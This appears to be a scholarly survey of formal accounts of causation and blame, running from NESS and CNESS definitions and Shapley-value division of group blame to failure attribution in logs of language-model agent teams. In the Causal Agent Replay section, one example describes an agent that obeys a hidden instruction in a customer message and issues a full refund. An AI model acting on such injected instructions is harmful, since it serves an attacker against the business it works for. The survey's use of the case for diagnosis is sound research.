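4. If any of these events was automatic, find the causes of its triggering condition in the same way. Continue until only actions and starting conditions are left.

The first three steps give the direct NESS-causes, and the fourth extends them into a chain. The first step applies Wright's idea to facts, because every fact in a backing is necessary for that backing to be sufficient. The second step applies it to events. The chain stops at an action because an action also requires an agent's decision, which the program does not explain. For facts already true at the start, the program adds placeholder events at time −1 to represent whatever happened earlier.

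A condition can have several backings, and events that contributed to any of them are causes. If two simultaneous events make the same fact true and either would have been enough, each belongs to its own sufficient set, so both are causes.

### The three-switch circuit

Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the definition with a circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. It is the electric-chair circuit again, but with three switches in parallel instead of two. Four people each control either the voltage source or one of the switches. Let l1, l2 and l3 mean that the first, second and third switches are closed, and let l4 mean that the source is on. The man receives a shock when this condition is true:

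ψ = (l1 and l4) or (l2 and l4) or (l3 and l4)

| Time | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Source | Events at this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed | Open | Open | Off | Switch 1 opens; switch 2 closes (e2) |
| 1 | Open | Closed | Open | Off | Switch 3 closes (e3); the source comes on (e4) |
| 2 | Open | Closed | Closed | On | |

To find the causes of the shock at time 2, the program considers each possible backing:

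- {l1, l4} does not hold, because switch 1 is open at time 2.
- {l2, l4} holds. Event e2 closed switch 2 at time 0, and it stayed closed. Event e4 turned on the source at time 1. This backing gives (e2, 0) and (e4, 1).
- {l3, l4} also holds. Event e3 closed switch 3 at time 1, so this backing gives (e3, 1) and (e4, 1).

The causes are {(e2, 0), (e3, 1), (e4, 1)}. Only e4 would pass the but-for test, because either closed switch would have carried the current without the other.

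Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out e3, since switch 2 closed first. They kept it because both switches were closed when the current began to flow. In their view, any leniency towards the person who closed the second switch belongs to Wright's policy stage. In the speaker-first version of the factories story, being second matters to causation only because the village had already lost its water before the second discharge could have any effect.

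*Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) gives an earlier definition that leads to a different answer. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the history of all actions so far, and distinguishes achievement causes, which bring about an effect, from maintenance causes, which protect an existing effect against a threat. Sarmiento and colleagues say that under this definition the two achievement causes of the shock would be turning on the source and switch 1 being closed at the start, while closing switch 2 would be a maintenance cause. Their comparison leaves out e3 because the definition allows only one action at a time.

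Switch 1 probably appears in this answer because turning on the source produces a shock only if at least one switch is closed. Switch 1 made that condition true at the start, and it stayed true because switch 2 closed as switch 1 opened, so tracing the condition back to its origin leads to switch 1. Sarmiento and colleagues object that switch 1 was open before the source came on, so it played no part in the shock. Under their definition, a single fact, such as "switch 2 is closed", keeps its cause for as long as it stays true, but the causes of a compound condition, such as "at least one switch is closed", at time 2 depend on which switches are closed at time 2.

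This seems the better answer for assigning blame, because it would be unfair to blame whoever left switch 1 closed for a shock that came entirely through two other switches. Maintenance causes concern who kept something going, which would matter if the current had been flowing from the beginning. Part of the disagreement may also come from the limits of the earlier language. Batusov and Soutchanski wrote that many of the philosophers' examples could not be modelled faithfully without explicit time, simultaneous actions and natural events, and they argue that faithful modelling can ease long-standing disagreements between definitions.

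### Both versions of the factories

Sarmiento and colleagues model the factories with two actions and two automatic events:

| Event | When it occurs | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Start speaker production | An agent decides | Speaker waste; jobs |
| Start medicine production | An agent decides | Medicine waste; doses of medicine |
| Discharge | There is speaker waste, or there is medicine waste and the treatment plant is broken | Pollution too high for the water plant |
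| Water plant failure | Pollution is too high | The village has no water |

In the simultaneous version, both factories start production at time 0, the discharge occurs at time 1, the water plant fails at time 2, and the village has no water at time 3. Working backwards, the program finds that the failure caused the loss of water, and that the discharge caused the failure by raising the pollution. The condition that triggered the discharge has two backings, and both held. One is the speaker waste, and the other is the medicine waste together with the broken treatment plant. The earliest causes in the chain are therefore the start of speaker production, the start of medicine production and the already broken treatment plant.

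The last of these is not anyone's action in the model, because the plant broke before the history begins. If the modeller began the history at the start of the month, the chain might lead to someone who neglected a repair, provided the model treated the neglect as an event.

In the speaker-first version, medicine production starts one time step later and helps to trigger a second discharge. By then the pollution is already too high, so the second discharge has no actual effect on it. Starting medicine production therefore caused the second discharge but nothing that happened to the village, and only starting speaker production counts as an action that caused the loss. Halpern's definition gives the same verdict, but we had to imagine medicine waste that failed to have its usual effect, whereas the program uses only what happened.

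This verdict depends on treating "pollution too high" as a single fact. Under the same model, the medicine factory is also not a cause of any hourly failure in the weeks that followed, because its waste never changed that fact from false to true. To capture the medicine factory's contribution, the modeller would need separate facts for speaker pollution and medicine pollution, with either one enough to stop the water plant each hour. Both facts would be true once the second discharge arrived, and both factories would be causes of each later failure.

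### What the program and its proofs guarantee

Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into answer set programming. The program has four parts. The first describes the possible events and the starting state, the second lists which agent does what and when, the third works out what happens, and the fourth finds the causes. The last two stay the same from case to case, so someone analysing a new accident has to write only the first two.

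The fourth part contains a rule for each step of the definition. The rule for going back through a chain, slightly simplified, is:

ness(E1, F) :- actual(E1, E2), ness(E2, F)

Event E1 is a NESS-cause of fact F if E1 is an actual cause of event E2 and E2 is a NESS-cause of F. An actual cause of E2 is a NESS-cause of the condition that triggered E2.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program is sound, meaning that every cause it reports is a cause under the definition, and complete, meaning that it reports every such cause. They give three theorems, one each for direct NESS-causes, NESS-causes and actual causes of events.

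The theorems require the modeller to write each condition as a list of alternatives, none of which makes another redundant. If someone wrote the trigger for the discharge as "speaker waste, or speaker waste and doses of medicine", the second alternative would add nothing, and the definition would exclude it because it is not minimal. The program would still apply it, and would report the start of medicine production as a cause even if the treatment plant worked perfectly.

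These guarantees show that the program matches the definition, but not that Wright's account of causation is correct or that the modeller described the river accurately. They are still useful in a dispute over blame, because a critic of a verdict can rule out a programming error in these rules and concentrate on the definition or the description of the case.

The whole approach rests on three strong assumptions:

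- The world is deterministic, so the same events in the same state always have the same effects.
- Time passes in discrete steps.
- The program knows the full starting state and every action that followed.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet outside a simulation. In the *Burrage* case, nobody could say which combinations of drugs would have been enough to kill Joshua Banka, and the program would need this information to start. The two factories' production software could log every action it takes, but the log would not include how much pollution the water plant can handle.

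Sarmiento and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under this definition, only the preempting act is a cause in cases of preemption, while both acts are causes in duplicative and symmetric cases. In the circuit, for example, two switches that closed at different times each supply a backing, so both closings count as causes.

Ruta Liepina and colleagues argued that the NESS test can't handle preemption because it doesn't capture the order of events. Sarmiento and colleagues respond with the proof, and say the problem comes mainly from the formal language used to express the test. But the proof covers only pairs of acts that each have a single path to the outcome.

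### NESS and CNESS in causal models

Beckers writes the NESS test in terms of causal models instead of an action language. Neither Pearl nor Wright had encouraged this. Pearl found the intuition behind the test appealing but thought that logical necessity and sufficiency were the wrong tools for expressing it. According to Beckers, Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and doubts that structural equations can capture it. Beckers replies that a structural equation is just a set of Wright's causal laws. For example, Harm := S or (M and T) combines the laws "if S, then Harm" and "if M and T, then Harm".

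Beckers builds the definition in three stages:

1. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take.
2. X = x directly NESS-causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for the outcome, and the rest of the set is not sufficient.
3. X = x NESS-causes an outcome if a path of direct NESS-causes leads from one to the other.

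This definition avoids the counterexamples to Halpern's. When the medicine factory's agent copies the speaker factory's (M := S), both discharges are still causes, because M and T still form a sufficient set and M is a necessary part of it. The same reasoning applies to the gang members who fire with their leader. When A loads B's gun and B does not shoot, the loading is not a cause of the prisoner's death, because the loading could only be a necessary part of a set in which B shoots. In Beckers's six variants of the factories case, this definition gives the same verdicts as his 2021 definition.

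But NESS also finds causes where there seem to be none. Beckers imagines two assassins who aim at the same victim. If both shoot, the first assassin's bullet arrives first, and the victim collapses and so dodges the second bullet:

Hits1 := Shoots1

Hits2 := Shoots2 and not Hits1

Dies := Hits1 or Hits2

Suppose that the first assassin does not shoot and the second one does. The second bullet hits because the second assassin fired and the first bullet did not hit. Hits1 = 0 is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set for Hits2 = 1, and there is a path of direct NESS-causes:

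Shoots1 = 0 → Hits1 = 0 → Hits2 = 1 → Dies = 1

Under NESS, then, the first assassin caused the death by not shooting. The factories have the same structure in the speaker-first model, so if the speaker factory stayed shut and the medicine factory polluted the lake, NESS would count staying shut as a cause of the harm. In the action-language model, staying shut is not an event and so cannot be a cause, but this rule also excludes omissions that deserve blame.

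To exclude the first assassin, Beckers adds a counterfactual condition and calls the result CNESS, for "counterfactual NESS". X = x is a CNESS-cause if it NESS-causes the outcome along some path, and X has an alternative value that would not NESS-cause the outcome along the same path or any part of it. If the first assassin had shot, he would have killed the victim through Shoots1, Hits1 and Dies. All three lie on the path above, so shooting would have caused the death along part of the same path. Not shooting is therefore not a CNESS-cause.

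The reference to paths in CNESS is essential. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative not NESS-cause the outcome by any path. Suppose that both assassins shoot and the first one's bullet kills the victim. If he had not shot, his not shooting would have NESS-caused the death through the second bullet, so the earlier definition wrongly implies that his shot did not cause the death. Under CNESS his shot is a cause, because the alternative path includes Hits2, which was not on the path of his own bullet.

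CNESS still has trouble when an act only selects the route to an inevitable outcome. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, consider a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which makes a light flash. The current flows through the first circuit when the switch is up but would flow only through the second if it were down, so the position of the switch is a CNESS-cause of the flash. Halpern's definition gives the same result, as it did for the train whose two tracks rejoin. An action-language model with a separate fluent for each circuit would also trace the flash back to whoever moved the switch.

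Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition under which Suzy's throw is a cause but the switch is not. It requires every step between an act and its outcome to be a cause of the outcome too. They also show that no definition can separate the two cases if the model leaves out the intermediate steps. With a single equation, a preempting act and a switch look the same, because in both cases the alternative would have led to the outcome. Anyone who wants to blame the first assassin but not the person at the switch must therefore include variables such as Hits1 and Hits2.

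### Bochman's logical version

*Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (Bochman, 2018) formalises the same idea in the causal calculus, a logic whose rules state that one proposition causes another. This version needs neither a timeline nor an intervention. According to *A Logical Theory of Causality*, a BSPS review of Bochman's book on the subject, his definition applies to theories in which every rule's effect is a single fact or its negation. The equation for the factories would become two such rules, one from S to Harm and one from M and T to Harm.

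Beckers criticises this version because it can fail to count a but-for cause as a cause, and because it is not transitive, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. The first fault is serious because Wright designed the test to find causes that the but-for test misses. The second is more a departure from Wright, who meant NESS to be transitive, than a mistake about causation. CNESS is not transitive either. In the case of the silent first assassin, every link in the path is a CNESS-cause of the next, but his not shooting is not a CNESS-cause of the death.

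### Separating simultaneous moves

Karimian's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Regina, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, extends Batusov and Soutchanski's approach to agents who act simultaneously. At each step, every agent makes one move, and these moves form a joint action. The definition first finds the joint action that brought about the outcome. It then finds the smallest groups of moves within that action that would have been enough if all the others were replaced with a "wait" move that has no effect. The same procedure then finds what made those moves possible and effective.

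In Karimian's example, Suzy's stones are so small that she needs two throws to break a bottle, while Billy needs only one. Suzy picks up her stones at time 0 and throws the first at time 1, while Billy picks up his stone. At time 3 both throw, and the bottle breaks. The definition returns two separate chains:

- Suzy picks up her stones at time 0 and throws at times 1 and 3.
- Billy picks up his stone at time 1 and throws at time 3.

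No chain includes both throws at time 3, because either would have been enough. Karimian proves more generally that if two chains differ only in their first joint action, neither action's moves can be a subset of the other's. The test also gives the correct result for preemption. If Suzy throws at times 1 and 2 and Billy throws at time 3, Billy's throw appears in no chain.

For the simultaneous version of the factories story, this method gives a separate chain for each factory. Sarmiento and colleagues also count both factories as causes, but their final list combines the two routes. Separate chains are more informative for an investigator, who can see that each factory could have done the damage alone.

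The two definitions give different results for the three-switch circuit. At time 1, one person closes switch 3 while another turns on the source. Switch 2 is already closed, so turning on the source is enough to produce the shock, and Karimian's definition replaces the closing of switch 3 with "wait". The next step is to find what made turning on the source effective. No move did, because turning on the source would have produced a shock at any time since the start, first through switch 1 and then through switch 2. Turning on the source is therefore the only cause left. The definition excludes redundant moves from each chain, but here it also excludes the actions of the two people who closed the switches that carried the current to the man.

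## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Under the NESS test, both factories are causes of the village's loss in the simultaneous version of the story. The test doesn't measure how much responsibility each factory bears, because an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the Halpern-Pearl definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.

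### Counting the changes

An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. A but-for cause needs no changes, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose Mr B wins an election 11–0. If one voter had switched, he would still have won 10–1. Five voters would have to switch, making the count 6–5, before any one of his remaining supporters could change the result. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters is already decisive and has degree 1, while the five who voted against him have degree 0. In a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

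Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets other variables take values they never had, so each factory's discharge is a cause in its own right. In the simultaneous version, the loss would depend on either factory's discharge if the other factory had stayed shut. That is one change, so each factory's degree of responsibility is 1/2. On the board where nine of eleven members voted to keep selling a toxic product, three of the nine would have to switch before any of the remaining six votes was decisive, so each of the nine has degree 1/4.

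These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. The sum is 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election. In the factories case it is 3/2, because the two discharges add up to 1 and the broken treatment plant has degree 1/2.

Holding a variable at its actual value, as we did with LossByMedicine in the speaker-first version, does not count as a change, so the speaker factory's degree in that version is 1 and the medicine factory's is 0. But Chockler and Halpern note that a modeller might rule out some imagined situations as unreasonable, such as one where Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Suzy's throw then matters only if Billy does not throw, which is one change, and her degree falls from 1 to 1/2. The speaker factory's degree would fall in the same way if the modeller ruled out situations where untreated waste leaves the water clean.

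A program can find k by binary search, checking whether a given number of changes would be enough and then halving the remaining range. This takes few checks, but each one can be as hard as deciding whether something is a cause at all. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to test how well a system tolerates faults. If three states each satisfy a requirement, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system can lose any two and still meet the requirement.

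### Blame under uncertainty

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts, whereas people act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given its epistemic state before it acted:

Degree of blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

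Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and the rest hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet.

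The two measures can give opposite results. A marksman who killed the prisoner but was certain that he had a blank has a degree of blame of 0, while one who fired a blank but was certain that he had the bullet has a degree of blame of 1.

Suppose the speaker factory's automated agent assigns an 80% probability to the medicine factory discharging untreated waste at the same moment. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if that happened and 1 if it did not, so its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Even if the probability were 100%, its degree of blame would be 1/2. By contrast, HERA's Kantian principle permitted the speaker factory's discharge in those circumstances.

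The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case the degree of blame is high. Different legal theories use what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed, or what the agent believed afterwards. The medicine factory's agent could make the same excuse if it believed the treatment plant was working, but the excuse would be weak because the plant had been out of order since the beginning of the month.

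### When more wrongdoers mean less responsibility

A common worry about such measures is that each agent's responsibility shrinks as the number of wrongdoers grows. Suppose that ten factories discharge pollutants at once and that any one discharge would have been enough to cause the harm. The harm would depend on one factory's discharge only if the other nine had not discharged, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. If only one had discharged, its degree would have been 1. Its conduct and the harm are the same in both cases, so its degree is lower only because nine others did the same thing. Its degree of blame also falls if it expected the others to discharge, so a factory could lower its own blame by persuading its neighbours to pollute.

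Halpern's example of two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant gives an even stranger result. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company is a but-for cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If 50 kilograms are enough, each has a degree of 1/2. Each company is therefore twice as responsible when it could not have killed the fish alone as when it could have.

Chockler and Halpern could answer that they are not measuring guilt, since their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had. The degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on one act. This is useful to a campaigner, who can see that persuading one person would have been enough to change a 6–5 vote, and that changing an 11–0 vote would have taken six. This seems a good defence of the measure for diagnosis, but it gives a court no reason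 to divide a punishment by the number of offenders.

The law does not always reduce what each wrongdoer owes when there are several. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss joint and several liability, under which an injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. They think this rule more likely reflects other considerations besides blameworthiness than a view that each defendant is fully blameworthy, and that blameworthiness becomes relevant again when the defendants divide the payment among themselves.

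### Blaming the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern start from a case in which no individual bears much blame. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of the fishermen overfish. Each fisherman is almost certain that ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness measures how far an act raised the chance of an outcome, with a reduction for the cost of the alternative. Each fisherman thought his choice would make almost no difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. We also can't replace his beliefs with more reasonable ones, because his prediction was correct.

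Friedenberg and Halpern therefore consider what the fishermen could have done together. They might have lobbied for a limit on catches, or installed sensors to monitor each boat. For each course of action open to a group, the definition compares two probabilities of the bad outcome and takes the cost into account:

Group blameworthiness = (P₁ − P₂) × (N − extra cost) / N

P₁ is the probability of the outcome as things stood, and P₂ is what its probability would have been if the group had coordinated. The extra cost covers the effort of coordinating and the cost of what the members would then do. N determines how heavily cost counts. If P₁ − P₂ or the extra cost is negative, the formula uses 0 instead. A group's blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any feasible course of action.

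A group of fishermen has high blameworthiness if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, but blameworthiness close to 0 if no two of them speak the same language, because coordinating would be so difficult. A larger group is always at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, because it could do whatever the smaller group could.

To divide the group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, and record how much its blameworthiness rises when a given member joins. That member's share is the average rise over every possible order of joining. In symbols, with n agents in total, the share of agent j is the sum over every group G that contains j of:

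(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n! × [blame(G) − blame(G without j)]

Suppose that each factory was certain to discharge unless the two coordinated, and that together they could have kept the water clean at a moderate cost, which gives the pair a blameworthiness of 0.8. Neither could have kept the water clean alone, so the first factory to join adds 0 and the second adds 0.8. Each factory joins first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its share is the average, 0.4.

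Friedenberg and Halpern justify this division with three requirements:

- Efficiency: the individual shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

The economist H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

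Under this division, each agent's responsibility still shrinks as the group grows. Group blameworthiness is never more than 1, so if the hundred fishermen are alike, efficiency and symmetry limit each one's share to at most 1/100. The definition explains why the group is to blame, but a fisherman who considers only his own share has little more reason for concern than before.

The philosopher D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that some collective blame cannot be divided at all. He compared it to a delicious stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine rather than from a measurable amount each adds. Friedenberg and Halpern reply only that he would seem to reject efficiency. This locates the disagreement correctly, because without efficiency there is no reason to expect individual shares to add up to the group's total blame.

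### A committee that fails to pass a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern test the definition on a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone thinks it would be better if the bill passed, but five members vote no for reasons of their own, and it fails. In the basic case, a member who voted no believes each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes any n members could have applied social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would have raised everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

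If all seven had applied pressure, each of the other six would have had a 95% chance of voting yes. The bill would then have been about 45 percentage points more likely to pass, at a cost of 700. With N at 5,000, a value that fits the reported results, the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

| How the member differs from the basic case | Group's blameworthiness | Her own share |
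|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would have cost 500, not 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3n points, not 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150n, not 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others had a 40% chance of voting yes, not 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group could have achieved less, so its blameworthiness falls. The member's own share rises slightly, because changing her vote matters more when she can't rely on persuading others. A member who voted yes still gets a small share, because she could have pressured her colleagues.

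Each row uses one member's beliefs, so the shares in different rows do not add up to the blame of any group. A court dividing compensation among the members would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs and apply it to all of them. Friedenberg and Halpern leave that choice to whoever applies the definition.

### Blame across a series of decisions

The committee's members vote once, and Friedenberg and Halpern restrict their definition to one action per agent, but many harms come from a series of actions. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez applied the Shapley value to tort cases in which the damage each party causes depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results fit some earlier court decisions. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic use cooperative game theory to study the same problem for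 artificial agents.

Researchers often model a group of agents with a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each time step, every agent chooses an action, and these actions and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. An early action can affect the final outcome both by changing the state and by changing what other agents do later. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teams of language-model agents, describes two attempts to measure these effects. *Agent-Specific Effects* estimates how much of an action's influence passes through the responses of other agents. A later paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues divides an action's total effect into a part that passes through other agents' behaviour and a part that passes through changes in the environment.

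Suppose the speaker factory's discharge leaves the village without water for ten hours, and the medicine factory's agent responds by starting production, which prolongs the shortage by six hours. The total effect of the speaker factory's decision is sixteen hours, six of which come through the medicine factory's decision. This division is useful because an investigator may want to hold the speaker factory responsible for the ten hours but not for how another agent responded. It does not settle whether the investigator should do so, which is the question Berreby and colleagues raised when they separated causing from enabling.

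### Searching a log for the decisive error

The same question arises for teams of language-model agents, programs that use large language models to plan, call software tools and message each other. When a team fails at a task, its log can contain a hundred steps, and a developer wants to know which one to fix. Failure-attribution programs search the log for the agent and the step responsible.

Most of them look for the decisive error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, define it in two stages:

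1. A step is a candidate if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.
2. If there are several candidates, the earliest is the decisive error.

The first stage is a but-for test, except that it replaces the act with a correct one instead of removing it. The second stage picks a single culprit. This helps a developer decide where to start, since an early error often leads to later ones.

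The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks, including web searches and general reasoning problems. Human experts labelled the decisive error in each log, reaching agreement over several rounds. The 126 logs from automatically generated teams average about 9 steps, while the other 58, mostly from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, average about 52.

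Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly decided which half contained the error. The table compares these methods with random guessing and two later programs. It shows the percentage of logs in which each method found the right agent or the right step when it was also given the correct answer to the task.

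| Method | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time | 36.0 | 6.6 | 39.7 | 27.4 |
| Repeated halving | 51.7 | 6.9 | 44.1 | 24.0 |
| FAMAS | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

A model that reads the whole log often finds the right agent but rarely the right step. On the generated logs, it finds the step less often than random guessing does.

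CHIEF, a program built by Wang, Wu and colleagues, first divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links these records in a graph that shows which results later steps relied on. For each subtask, a language model describes what success would have looked like, and the program works backwards to find where the team departed from that description. Finally, CHIEF discards errors that a step inherited from earlier steps and errors that the team later corrected. CHIEF does not rerun the task, whereas FAMAS reruns it many times and compares the runs statistically. FAMAS found more of the right steps in the long hand-built logs, but it used about eight times as much text per log as CHIEF.

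### Errors that work together

A but-for rule has the same problem with a team of software agents as with two factories. Suppose two agents each make an error that would have ruined the answer on its own. Correcting only one still leaves a failure, so the log contains no decisive error. If the failure instead required both errors, correcting either one would have rescued the task. Both are then candidates for the decisive error, but only the earlier one counts as decisive under the rule, so the other agent receives no blame.

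Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for a single cause and that they have not tested it on failures that build up from several small errors. Qi and colleagues criticise the field in general for assuming a single cause, because real failures often have several interacting causes. They list one newer dataset, MP-Bench, with 289 logs in which human annotators could mark more than one step.

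*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adapts the criterion to joint errors. If no single correction would have rescued the task, the paper defines the decisive error as the step whose correction most reduces the failure. Its program, also called DCFA, uses a language model to list minor mistakes and draw a graph of which steps depend on which. It then corrects the steps in order, uses a model to predict the final answer after each correction, and measures how much closer the prediction comes to the right answer. It uses these scores to search the part of the graph around its first guess.

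In one log, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a program written in Unlambda. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked at step 9. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution from them. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12, because correcting that step did the most to repair the answer. That is a sensible place to fix the system, but the output leaves out the other two agents' contributions to the failure.

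DCFA's scores can also divide credit in ways that have little to do with responsibility. Suppose that steps 3 and 7 each contain an error that was enough on its own to ruin the answer. Correcting step 3 doesn't improve the answer, because step 7 is still wrong, so step 7 gets all the credit when the program reaches it. If both errors were needed to cause the failure, correcting step 3 would be enough to fix the answer, and step 3 would get all the credit.

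Across six language models, DCFA found the right step in an average of 44.8% of the generated logs and 20.7% of the hand-built ones. The best earlier method, ECHO, averaged 32.3% and 16.7%. These figures can't be used to rank DCFA against CHIEF, because the two evaluations used different models. In CHIEF's evaluation, ECHO found the right step in 28.1% of the hand-built logs, compared with 16.7% in DCFA's. DCFA's developers describe it as a tool for diagnosis, not an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability. That seems right, because it names the wrong step in most logs.

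### Replaying a run

A program can run the agent again to test what would have happened, instead of relying on a model's prediction. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model in which each step depends on the earlier ones, and intervenes on one step at a time. The basic intervention keeps everything before the step the same, lets the agent make that decision again, and continues the run to the end. The program repeats this many times, because language models can respond differently to the same input, and measures how often the run still fails.

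In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The program should identify the decision rather than the more obvious step of issuing the refund, because the agent had already made its decision by then.

Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah's rule therefore selects the latest step at which redoing the decision still makes a measurable difference. Who&When's rule selects the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. When a failure requires two errors, Shah's rule selects the later one and Who&When's rule the earlier one.

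Shah adds the Shapley value to deal with such cases. The program keeps some steps of a run as they were, redoes the others, and computes how often the run fails. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. The run fails with probability 0.09 if both are redone, 0.3 if one bad step is kept and the other redone, and 1 if both are kept. Whichever bad step is kept first adds 0.21 to the probability of failure, and the other adds 0.7, so each step's share is the average, 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about 0 for the third. Testing one step at a time would count the damage more than once, since redoing the run from the first bad step lowers the failure rate by 0.91 and redoing the second lowers it by 0.7.

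A developer cannot tell from equal shares how two errors combined. Suppose that redoing a step always corrects it. Each error then gets a share of 1/2 whether the failure needed both errors or either would have been enough. Fixing one step would have saved the run in the first case but not in the second. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the cases, because it is 1 for each error if both were needed and 1/2 if either was enough.

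Shah's tests used artificial models with known causes, so they show that the method finds the right answer in simple cases, but not how it would perform on Who&When. The method also needs tools that it can safely rerun. For example, it should not be connected to a real bank account while it replays a refund decision dozens of times.

### Faults outside the agents

An agent can also fail because of something that no agent did, just as the medicine factory's waste did harm only because its treatment plant was broken. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, describes an agent handling a payment problem. The agent checks the payment processor, sees that the payment is pending, waits, checks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through four minutes earlier, but the message reporting it was lost. The customer has paid but never receives the goods. If a causal model contains only the agent's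 steps, an attribution program has to blame one of those steps.

Sharma tested this on 545 cases with known causes, using a simulated payment system that can replay a case exactly with any message restored. In some cases, the agent made a poor decision. In the others, one or two message faults caused the loss, and other faults were present but did no harm. The table shows how often four methods named a true cause.

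| Method | One fault (169 cases) | Two faults, both needed (126) | Two faults, either enough (70) | Agent's decision (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's actions only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair one fault at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the first row were inevitable, because a method that considers only the agent's actions cannot identify a lost message as a cause. In the experiment, the method attributed to the agent $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused. Sharma modelled this method on the kinds of intervention that Causal Agent Replay and similar programs use, but did not run those programs.

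The third column repeats the factories problem, so repairing one fault at a time finds nothing. Searching for a set of repairs works for the same reason as Andreas and colleagues' method of testing votes in groups. It also took an average of only 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley value. But the smallest set only lists what to fix. If a loss occurred only because two faults combined, the set contains just one of them, whereas the Shapley value divides the loss between both. In one case, a lost message and a reordered one together cost a merchant $28, and the Shapley value assigned $14 to each.

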